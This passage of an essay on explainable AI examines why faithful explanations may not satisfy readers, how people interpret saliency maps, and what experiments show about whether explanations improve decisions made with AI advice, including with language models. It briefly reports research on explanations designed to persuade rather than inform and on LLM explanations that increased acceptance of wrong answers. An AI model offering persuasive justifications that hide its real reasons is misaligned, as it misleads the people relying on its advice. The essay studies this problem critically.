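The argument shows only that an explanation can be faithful or satisfying without being both, not that this is usual. A map's accuracy depends on the land and its popularity depends on hikers, but accurate maps tend to be popular because hikers complain when a bad map gets them lost. People who read an explanation of an AI system's output rarely get such a clear sign that the explanation was wrong, though Dana might if she pays off her cards and applies again.

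A faithful explanation can fail to satisfy in at least four ways.

### A process too long to follow

Two hundred weights are very few by current standards. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, mentions networks with hundreds of billions of connections. Reading out 100 billion weights at one per second would take over 3,000 years.

The developers of a neural network know how each unit works, how the units connect and how training adjusted them. As Fleisher points out, they may still not know why the network does what it does. A complete record of the calculation would be the most faithful account possible, but it wouldn't answer that question. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, ask how, for large systems, anyone could compute explanations that are faithful, complete and understandable all at once.

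Length alone might be manageable. People can follow a long recipe because each step has an obvious purpose, and they can skip the steps they don't care about. Fleisher reports that networks whose parts have recognisable jobs are in many cases less accurate than those whose parts don't.

### Features that match no human concept

Even if we knew which features of the world a network responds to, Fleisher expects that many of them would look "inscrutable or gerrymandered". Imagine a network that identifies birds partly by feature 4,071, which responds to curved beaks, some kinds of gravel and the edges of wire fences. The explanation "The network answered 'heron' because feature 4,071 was active" may be perfectly faithful, but most people would learn nothing from it.

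*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) gives a more ordinary example. If someone asks why a car is red, one true answer is that it reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres. This is useless to someone who doesn't know what a wavelength is. She could learn that in a physics lesson, but nobody can teach her what feature 4,071 is until someone works out what its parts have in common, if anything.

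Readers would prefer to call the feature "beaks", but that name would leave them confused when the network detected a heron in an empty car park. Some features are easier to name. The researchers who got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer "Sacramento" had found a feature that they could reasonably call "Texas".

### A bad reason

Sometimes people understand the true reason for a system's decision at once and dislike it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives the hypothetical example of a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A system wrongly labels it negative because, in its training data, "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", partly because people also write "not disappointed". If the review had been about Hawaii, the system would have labelled it positive.

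As with Trojan explanations, one component highlights words and another answers from those words alone. The first component picks "negative" because of the word "Iran". But it highlights "disappointed", because it learned to highlight from examples made by people, who avoid giving a country as a reason for disliking a film. The second component then answers "negative". The highlight is faithful by the usual definition, because the second component received nothing else, but it hides the influence of "Iran" on the answer.

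An explanation that named "Iran" would be more faithful to the whole system, and many readers would find it unacceptable, though not necessarily unsatisfying. A developer who wants to know why the system got this review wrong would be pleased, because she now knows what to fix. Readers object to the decision itself. In Miller's distinction between explaining and justifying, "Iran" explains the label well but doesn't justify it. Someone who wanted a justification will be dissatisfied, and a questionnaire that measures only satisfaction won't show why.

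Jacovi and Goldberg object on ethical grounds to designing explanations to persuade. They argue that a person who asks for an explanation of an AI system's output wants to understand how the system reached it, not to be persuaded that it is correct. If designers aim to persuade, they turn the system's innocent mistakes into something like lies. A company that chose explanations by their ratings might well choose "disappointed" over "Iran".

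### An accurate explanation that readers misunderstand

People explain each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They do the same for things that have neither. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as having emotions and intentions.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish causal attribution, which only identifies what caused what, from social attribution, in which readers also assign intentions to the system. A faithful explanation gets the causes right, but the intentions readers add may not fit how the system works.

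Highlighted words are a good example. A student might highlight the most important parts of a text before forming an opinion, while a lawyer might decide first and then highlight whatever supports her case. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two imaginary systems that both classify a mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice". The other highlights a fair summary, which its second component uses to classify the review. A reader who expects a summary will misunderstand the first system, which must have classified the review before highlighting anything.

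Their remedy is to make the system work like the lawyer and to let readers know it:

1. The system answers using the full text.
2. It selects words that support this answer.
3. It checks that it would give the same answer from those words alone.

Readers can then correctly treat the highlighted words as supporting evidence, but not as the whole reason. In the review about Iran, the system could highlight "disappointed" and pass the check if that word alone also produced a negative answer.

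Readers also fill in what an explanation leaves out. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt on its camera made it read a 20 km/h sign as 50, so it drove at 50, and then a bump threw it off the road. If the accident report mentioned only the speed and the bump, everything in it would be true, but a reader could easily conclude that the car ignores speed limits. Each of the many explanation methods Jacovi and colleagues examined leaves out at least one part of the story that people expect.

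### Reading a saliency map

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a more exact account of how people interpret saliency maps. On this account, people start by expecting an AI system to answer as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn for each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards answers whose maps are more similar to it.

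The theory uses Bayes' rule. Suppose Ella thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI called a picture a toaster and a 20% chance that it called it a quill. The saliency map looks much more like what she would have highlighted for a quill, so she considers this map eight times as likely if the AI answered "quill" as if it answered "toaster". The odds of "quill" against "toaster" become 0.20 × 8 to 0.80 × 1, or 2 to 1, so she now thinks there is a 67% chance that the AI answered "quill". In the theory, the likelihood of a map falls exponentially as it becomes less similar to the one the person would have drawn.

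To test this, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 pictures, 59 of which an image model had mislabelled. For each picture, participants guessed which of two labels the model had given. Forty-one people guessed without saliency maps and 46 with them. Other participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each label, which gave the researchers the maps people would draw.

Without saliency maps, people guessed 73% of the time that the model was right, though it was right on only a third of the pictures. The maps made people's guesses 14 percentage points more accurate when the model was wrong. When the model was right, the maps made them about 3 points less accurate, which could be due to chance. The theory's predictions for each picture correlated strongly with people's guesses (0.86). Part of this correlation came from people's guesses without a map, which the theory takes as its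 starting point, but including the map comparison significantly improved the predictions.

An accurate map could mislead someone who reads it this way. Suppose the model correctly answers "toaster" because of the kitchen counter, and a faithful map highlights the counter. Ella would have highlighted the toaster, so she decides the model must have answered something else.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. People guessed less accurately with a map on 33 of the 89 pictures, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor maps. With so few participants, some of the drops in accuracy were probably due to chance. The researchers also didn't ask people how satisfied they were.

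The average gain of 8 points also depends on the model being wrong so often. If the model were right on 90% of the pictures and the two effects stayed the same size, the maps would lower people's overall accuracy by about 1 point (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3).

### When a less faithful account predicts better

Faithfulness can also come apart from helpfulness. Imagine that a debt adviser wants to predict the bank's decisions on 100 applicants who differ from Dana in only a few ways. She can use the full account, which is the list of 200 weights, or a short one: the bank lends to people like Dana only if they have low card balances and no missed payments. These numbers are invented:

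| | Full account | Short account |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it matches the model | 100 | 85 |
| Cases in which the adviser applies it correctly | 65 | 100 |
| Correct predictions | 65 | 85 |

The full account is always right, but the adviser gets the arithmetic wrong in 35 cases. The bank either lends or refuses, so each mistake gives her the wrong answer. She never misapplies the short account, which is wrong in only 15 cases, so it gives her 20 more correct predictions despite being less faithful.

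This result depends on how accurately the adviser can apply the full account. The full account would be better if she applied it correctly in more than 85 of the 100 cases, and with a spreadsheet she could get all 100 right.

The example also depends on what "faithful" means. The short account would score higher on Mayne and colleagues' prediction test. If that score defined faithfulness, the argument's first premise would be false as stated, because the score depends partly on the reader. But satisfaction would still be separate from faithfulness. The adviser may find the short account satisfying because it is clear, but she might find the story about low income equally clear, even if it matched the model in only 50 cases.

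### Simplifications that are true enough

One reply to the argument is that an explanation doesn't need to be perfectly faithful. The philosopher Catherine Elgin says that a scientific model can be "true enough" if it is wrong only in ways that don't matter for its purpose. So perhaps we can simplify a faithful explanation until it satisfies people without losing anything important.

Fleisher uses this idea to defend methods such as LIME. Critics object that LIME's simple equation works quite differently from the network it is supposed to explain, and sometimes gives a different answer, so it only rationalises the network's output. Fleisher replies that scientific models often have both faults and still help us understand the world. The ideal gas law, for instance, falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions make almost no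 difference to the pressure.

Some simplifications mislead. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. To separate successful idealisations from deceptive explanations, Sullivan borrows Strevens's rule that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

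The debt adviser's short account is wrong in 15 cases, so it leaves out something that matters in those cases. If they are all applicants who scored 599 or 601, the account is a bit like the gas law, which also fails in extreme conditions. If they are all self-employed people, whom the model penalises heavily, it is more like the nitrogen model, because the people most affected by that penalty would not learn from the account why they were refused. Overall agreement would be 85% either way. That isn't unusually low, since Sullivan cites a test in which the best feature-attribution method agreed with the original model nearly 85% of the time.

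Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, add that people who receive a simplified model need to know where it works and where it fails. Engineers can safely use Newton's physics because they know when it fails. Few explanations of an AI system's output come with this information. Sullivan also concludes that leading feature-attribution methods and methods that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision often fail as idealisations.

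This reply is right that an explanation can be both satisfying and faithful enough. But it doesn't refute the argument, which says only that the two can come apart. Nor can readers use their satisfaction to tell a good simplification from a bad one, because a neat assumption about nitrogen can feel as clear as a neat assumption about gases. (Some philosophers add that only the true parts of an idealisation help us understand, and the false parts are merely convenient. That fits the debt adviser, who benefits because her account is short, not because it is wrong in 15 cases.)

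### Whether an account nobody can follow explains anything

A second reply is that the list of weights isn't an explanation, at least for Dana. Besold and Uckelman hold that a reason explains something to someone only if it is relevant to her question, lets her act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. On this view, the wavelength answer explains the car's colour to a physicist but not to someone who has never heard of wavelengths.

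Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches a similar position for different reasons. Explanations in the traditional sense have to be true, and he thinks nobody can give one for a single decision by a very complex model. He therefore wants researchers to aim for understanding instead, which doesn't require every detail to be true. For example, an engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though that physics is strictly speaking false. A subway map likewise distorts the distances between stations but helps passengers understand the network better.

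If we accept this view, the 200 weights that fail to satisfy Dana are a faithful record but not an explanation. That mostly renames the problem, because the bank still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to make its account understandable. Páez himself says that fidelity has to be balanced against comprehensibility.

The view also doesn't help with the review of the film on Iran, since anyone can understand that explanation. Even on this view, satisfaction isn't a reliable sign of understanding. Páez warns that a simplified model can give people false assurance that they have understood.

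Besold and Uckelman leave open the difficult question of how much truth an explanation needs. People once explained thunder by Thor's hammer or Zeus's thunderbolts. These explanations answered their question and gave them something to do, such as make a sacrifice. Besold and Uckelman count them as poor explanations because they are so far from the truth. The debt adviser would have to know how much truth is needed before she could decide whether 85 matches out of 100 are enough.

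If an account that Dana can't follow doesn't count as an explanation, the bank may see no reason to release it. A consumer group with a statistician then couldn't check whether the short account left out something important.

### Using simpler models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the conflict by changing the model. She argues that explaining a black box (a model that people can't follow) after the fact encourages bad practices, and she wants important decisions to use models that are interpretable from the start. If Dana's bank scored ten factors instead of 200, a complete account would fit on a postcard. That account would still match all 100 cases in the debt adviser's table, and the adviser could probably apply it correctly in nearly all of them.

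This proposal is consistent with the argument for replacing black boxes. There would be much less reason to replace them if their explanations were reliably faithful whenever they satisfied people.

Fleisher accepts that we should prefer interpretable models when they are about as accurate as black boxes, and Rudin says they are for many uses. But Fleisher notes that many developers find complex networks clearly more accurate for tasks such as recognising images and translating text. For those tasks, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an interpretable model.

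A model of a simple type can also be hard to follow. Dana's bank already uses such a model, which only multiplies and adds but does so 200 times. Páez quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who observes that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a small neural network. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether people make better decisions when they can see how a simple model works.

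Even a short scorecard can contain bad reasons or be misunderstood. It might deduct 20 points for Dana's postcode, and she would fully understand the reason and be furious. Or it might deduct 15 points because she recently applied to three other lenders. She could take this to mean that the bank punishes disloyalty, when the deduction is there only because people who apply to several lenders at once are less likely to repay.

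## Whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

Dana's bank could send her score to a loan officer, who would decide whether to follow the model's advice. Many AI systems similarly label a scan or score an applicant and leave the final decision to a person. Designers add explanations partly to help people notice when the advice is wrong. Experiments suggest that the advice often improves people's decisions, but that explaining it usually adds little.

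### Accepting the right advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are two ways to get this wrong:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

Researchers worry more about over-reliance, but *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that doctors can also make worse decisions by distrusting good advice.

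Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge answers that supposedly came from an AI system. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The answer given was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", although the text on the screen said "Khagan". Half of the answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this. They rarely under-relied on the AI, accepting 515 of 544 right answers (95%), but they over-relied on it by accepting 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%).

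How often people accept advice doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a loan officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the system's advice is right in 80 of them. If she rejects the advice, she gives the opposite answer. These numbers are invented:

| | Right advice she accepts | Wrong advice she accepts | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 |
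| Explanation A | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| Explanation B | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 84 |

Explanation A makes her accept 10 percentage points more of both the right advice and the wrong advice. She is no better at telling them apart, but she makes six more correct decisions because most of the advice is right. If the system were right only 40 times in 100, the same change would lower her score from 68 to 66. Explanation B helps her tell right advice from wrong without making her accept more advice overall, so it would improve her decisions with either system.

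An experiment with an accurate system can therefore find that explanations improve decisions even if all they do is make people more trusting.

What the officer would have decided alone also matters, since she may accept advice she already agreed with. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, therefore count only the cases in which advice changes someone's mind. A "positive consultation" changes a wrong answer to a right one, and a "negative consultation" does the reverse.

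### The experiments of 2021 to 2023

Gagan Bansal and colleagues noticed a similar problem in earlier research. Explanations had improved decisions only in experiments where the AI system alone was more accurate than the person and the system working together, so people would have done best by accepting all of the system's advice.

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested systems that were about as accurate as the participants, so that person and system could correct each other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the system's answer and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or an expert's written reasons for a logic answer.

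Advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Like explanation A, the explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The comparison was demanding because people could already use a confidence score to help judge when to doubt the advice. Still, a confidence score is much easier to produce than an explanation.

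Also in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a simple model works. This matters for Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes with interpretable models. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

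People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely when doing so would have helped. They were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as overpricing a small apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the weights gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked what was odd about the apartment.

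This result separates the ability to predict a model's output from the ability to recognize its mistakes. The model multiplies the number of bathrooms by a fixed weight, so anyone who knows the weight can predict that the model will price this apartment highly. But they need to know something about apartments to see that the price is too high.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations with 457 American clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw advice from an ordinary AI model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. The biased model might, for example, favour pneumonia because the patient was over 80. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. When the model was biased,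 the highlighted parts had little to do with the diagnosis.

Clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right without advice. The table shows how many percentage points the advice added or subtracted.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians did slightly better with explanations in both rows. But the difference for the biased model was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may have helped a little, but they didn't protect clinicians from the biased model. They should have been useful here, because a doctor who looked closely could have seen that the model was using the wrong part of the picture.

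### Pooling the results

Single experiments are often too small to detect a modest benefit. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference.

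*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people classified things such as texts or images. Each study gave different people different kinds of support.

| Comparison | Average benefit (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
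| Explained advice against advice alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a benefit of 0.52 standard deviations is about 6 points and one of 0.09 is about 1 point. Most of the improvement seems to come from the advice.

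The weakest studies reported the largest benefits. For example, some had excluded eligible participants after assigning them to groups, which can make the groups differ. When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the average benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

When Haag removed five unusual results, the average stayed at about 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared. This suggests that the small average isn't mainly the result of large benefits in some studies offsetting serious harm in others. The kind of explanation didn't reliably matter. The average benefit was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for explanations of what would have changed the result.

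This small benefit may not mean that people relied on advice more appropriately. Haag couldn't test whether the system's accuracy mattered, so some of the 0.09 benefit could come from people accepting more advice that happened to be mostly right.

Reviews of medical studies are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnoses and four reported no change. But counting studies gives a tiny benefit as much weight as a large one. Many of the studies also compared diagnoses before and after clinicians saw the system's output. If the advice and the explanation appeared together, any improvement could be due to the advice rather than the explanation.

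*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a stronger result, from an experiment in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with advice alone and with explained advice. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless lesions they recognised, was 79.9% with advice alone and 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant difference. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

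This experiment isolated the effect of the explanation, and its participants were experts. But the same people worked under both conditions, so practice could have affected the result, and Haag excluded such designs from his meta-analysis for that reason. The gain of 2.8 points is an average, and over a quarter of the dermatologists got worse. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation by revealing them at different stages of a single decision. It concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

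Matschak and colleagues studied why explanations might both help and harm decisions. In their 2026 experiment, 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI system, either with or without an explanation of which features mattered. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was associated with fewer changes from right answers to wrong ones. But seeing the system as transparent also made people think it was more competent and more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with more changes from right to wrong. The researchers found no comparable effects on changes from wrong answers to right ones.

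This would explain why average effects are so small, since the help and the harm would partly cancel out. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not how much people trusted the system or held it responsible. People who trust AI may also differ in other ways that make them easier to mislead. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) is consistent with this account. Its experiment found that explanations written by a language model made people accept more advice, much of it wrong, without changing their overall accuracy.

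### Advice that is cheap to check

Most people would need several minutes to find the prime factors of 8,051. If a system answers "83 and 97", anyone can check by multiplying them.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer in this way. Most explanations of AI advice don't, because they describe how the system reached its answer rather than whether the answer is right. Pafla and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's point that feature scores may suggest which features are relevant but usually don't let a person verify the recommendation. The loan officer could have all 200 weights and understand Dana's score perfectly, and still not know whether Dana would repay the loan.

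Fok and Weld explain how a faithful explanation can be useless for a decision, but their argument may be slightly too strong, because an explanation can also expose a bad reason. If the officer learns that the model marked Dana down for a missed payment that was the bank's mistake, she has grounds to reject the advice even if she can't verify that Dana will repay. But she has to notice the mistake, and the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment mostly didn't benefit from similar clues.

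Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) added that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Suppose a participant earns 50 pence for each correct answer and the advice is wrong one time in five. Catching every mistake would earn her an extra 10 pence per question on average. If she values her time at half a penny per second, checking is worth up to 20 seconds. Solving the problem herself would take a minute, so she accepts the advice without checking. But she will check the advice if an explanation lets her do it in 10 seconds.

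They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit, and some people also saw an explanation, such as the suggested route drawn on the maze, which had to pass through a wall if the exit was wrong. When the maze was hard, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. The route made little difference when the maze was easy, presumably because people could solve it themselves about as quickly as they could check the route. Making the explanation harder to use or changing the payment also affected over-reliance, as the theory predicts.

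The theory may also explain why highlighting didn't help the people who judged answers about Genghis Khan. The texts had at most 175 words, so people could check an answer by reading the text. Pafla and colleagues suggest that highlighting might be more useful in longer texts.

Examples of similar cases might be easier to use than highlighted features, because they give people some independent evidence about the answer. If three earlier applicants very similar to Dana all repaid their loans, the officer has a reason to doubt a warning that Dana won't. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Valerie Chen and colleagues, one with tables of data and one with texts, in which examples were the only explanations that improved people's overall accuracy. With the tables, people who saw highlighted features scored lower than the control group. But examples had no reliable advantage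 in Haag's meta-analysis, so their benefit may depend on the task or on how good the examples are.

The main difficulty is that many important decisions, unlike mazes, depend on answers that can't be checked when the decision is made, so an explanation can't make checking easier. For example, nobody can check today whether a borrower will default in three years or whether a patient will respond to a drug.

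### Making people think about the advice

Even a checkable explanation doesn't help if nobody checks it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research suggesting that people treat explanations as a general sign of competence instead of evaluating their content. Having an explanation can then increase people's trust even when its content should reduce it.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways, called cognitive forcing functions, to make people engage with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. The AI system suggested a replacement and gave an explanation. Some participants saw both straight away, while others had to make their own choice first, ask to see the advice, or wait for it to appear.

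People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the explanation immediately, although they still accepted some. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so the people who most need prompting to think carefully may benefit least.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests asking users, "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" This resembles Hirt and Markman's remedy of explaining a second outcome, so it will probably work better if they can think of a plausible way for the advice to be wrong. A loan officer probably can, but a patient with no medical training may not be able to.

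Forced engagement also takes time. A radiologist who has to write down her own diagnosis before seeing the system's may be willing to do so for difficult scans but not for 100 routine ones. She might also become attached to her first answer and reject good advice, which would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Any test of these designs should therefore count both kinds of mistake.

If explanations rarely help people catch an AI system's errors, another option is to reduce those errors. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports that some researchers doubt whether medical AI needs explanations and would put more effort into validating its accuracy. Validation could have revealed that Jabbour's biased model did badly on patients over 80, without relying on each doctor to notice. But a model that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about some patients, and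 a doctor can't tell which ones from its overall accuracy.

### Ratings and decisions

Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them is much easier than testing their decisions. The experiment on judging answers measured both satisfaction and decisions, and compared several kinds of highlighting. Pafla and colleagues used two standard methods, conservative LRP and integrated gradients, to make saliency maps from a language model. They also asked 40 people to answer the questions and highlight the words that supported their answers. These human maps couldn't be faithful to the model, because those people were explaining their own answers. The researchers still told the experiment's participants that everything came from AI.

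They rated the human maps as more helpful than the machine ones. The gap between human maps and integrated gradients was 1.2 points on a five-point scale. But this is how often people judged the answers correctly:

| What people saw with the answer | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients map | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| No highlighting | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Conservative LRP map | 87 of 120 (73%) |
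| Human map | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (72%) |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, and each group had only about 15 people, so we can't conclude that the least popular map was the best. Individual participants' ratings are more revealing. People who were more satisfied with the explanations tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.25), as did people who rated them more helpful (−0.26) or trusted the system more (−0.38).

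Part of the reason is that half of the answers were wrong, which gave suspicious people an advantage. With a system that was right 95% of the time, suspicion would lead people to reject more correct answers, and the correlation might disappear or reverse. Like Herman, Pafla and colleagues suspect that people approve of explanations that match their expectations, and they noticed this habit in themselves while preparing the study.

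*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes mixed results on whether explanations help people judge a system's accuracy. In the studies it reviews, implausible explanations made people underestimate how accurate an image classifier was, while explanations of stock-price predictions helped people tell which predictions were correct.

People can be satisfied with an explanation even when the prediction is badly wrong. Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, built a model that predicts people's well-being from 20 questions about topics such as sleep and friendships. They gave 1,252 people in Canada a predicted score and showed most of them one of several kinds of explanation. Everyone then rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale and completed a standard well-being questionnaire, which gave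 the researchers a measured score to compare with the prediction.

Compared with no explanation, a chart of the most influential factors raised satisfaction by 0.92 points, a version that let people change their answers and see the score change raised it by 0.91, text by 0.85, and a numerical breakdown by 0.78. But satisfaction had no significant relationship with how wrong the prediction was. An extra 20 points of error on the 100-point scale went with only 0.07 points less satisfaction.

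People may have been reasonable to judge the explanations separately from the accuracy of the predictions. The model added up weighted answers, and the explanations drew on its actual weights, so someone could receive a good explanation of a bad prediction. People also didn't have to make any decisions with the score. But a company that surveyed these users about its explanations would learn almost nothing about whether its predictions were accurate.

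Satisfaction can matter for its own sake, especially to patients. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) had 80 students play patients whose AI system first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and later changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. Students who received reasons for each decision were more satisfied around the time of the change, when patients are likely to be worried. Another group learned at the start how the system worked and that its first diagnosis might be wrong. They were no more satisfied around that time than students who received no explanation, but at the end they said they better understood how the system had reached its diagnosis.

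In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people rated six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. Their preferences depended on the person and the kind of decision. Contrastive explanations, which Miller's survey suggests people would prefer, weren't generally the favourites or the easiest to understand.

In Buçinca's experiment on meals, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance on the AI, so choosing designs by their ratings could rule out the ones that work.

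## What readers take from a language model's explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers even when nobody asks them to. If you ask one whether skin or lungs contain more water, you will get a paragraph of supporting detail along with the answer. Most experiments on AI advice explained the advice with highlighted words or lists of factors, which look technical. A chatbot's paragraph reads more like a textbook, which people are used to believing.

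Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a language model's explanation describes why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it. That makes the explanation closer to what Miller calls a justification. It could still help readers tell right answers from wrong ones if right answers came with better justifications.

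### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read a language model's explanation of its answer to a trivia or multiple-choice exam question and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old.

One way to score people's estimates is to pick a right answer and a wrong one at random and check which one a person rated more likely to be right. Guessing would pick the right one 50% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher 59% or 60% of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Someone who saw those probabilities could have spotted doubtful answers much better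 than people who had only the explanations.

In a second experiment, people read explanations of different lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest. The researchers' analysis suggests that this difference is due to chance.

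The shortest explanations, of about nine words, gave people no useful information beyond the answer, because the researchers used "sure" and "not sure" regardless of how probable the model considered its answer. Even so, people were no better at spotting mistakes when they read a hundred words of argument than when they read the short version.

People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 52% for the model alone, and 45% of the time with PaLM 2, compared with 47% for the model alone. They usually kept the model's answer. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, and the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

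People did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, and found that in those cases people were better at judging which answers were right. But people's own answers didn't improve, because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

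Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people accept the right answers. They gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions based on children's books of surprising facts, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Half of its answers were wrong. The last column of the table shows people's accuracy averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

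| What Theta provided | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

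Explanations made people accept more right answers (up 11.0 percentage points) and more wrong ones (up 4.6 points). The larger increase for right answers slightly improved people's overall accuracy, but the researchers don't report a significant difference between the two increases. The loan officer's explanation A had a similar effect.

People also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included no sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51. So people could not use the apparent quality of an explanation to tell whether the answer was right.

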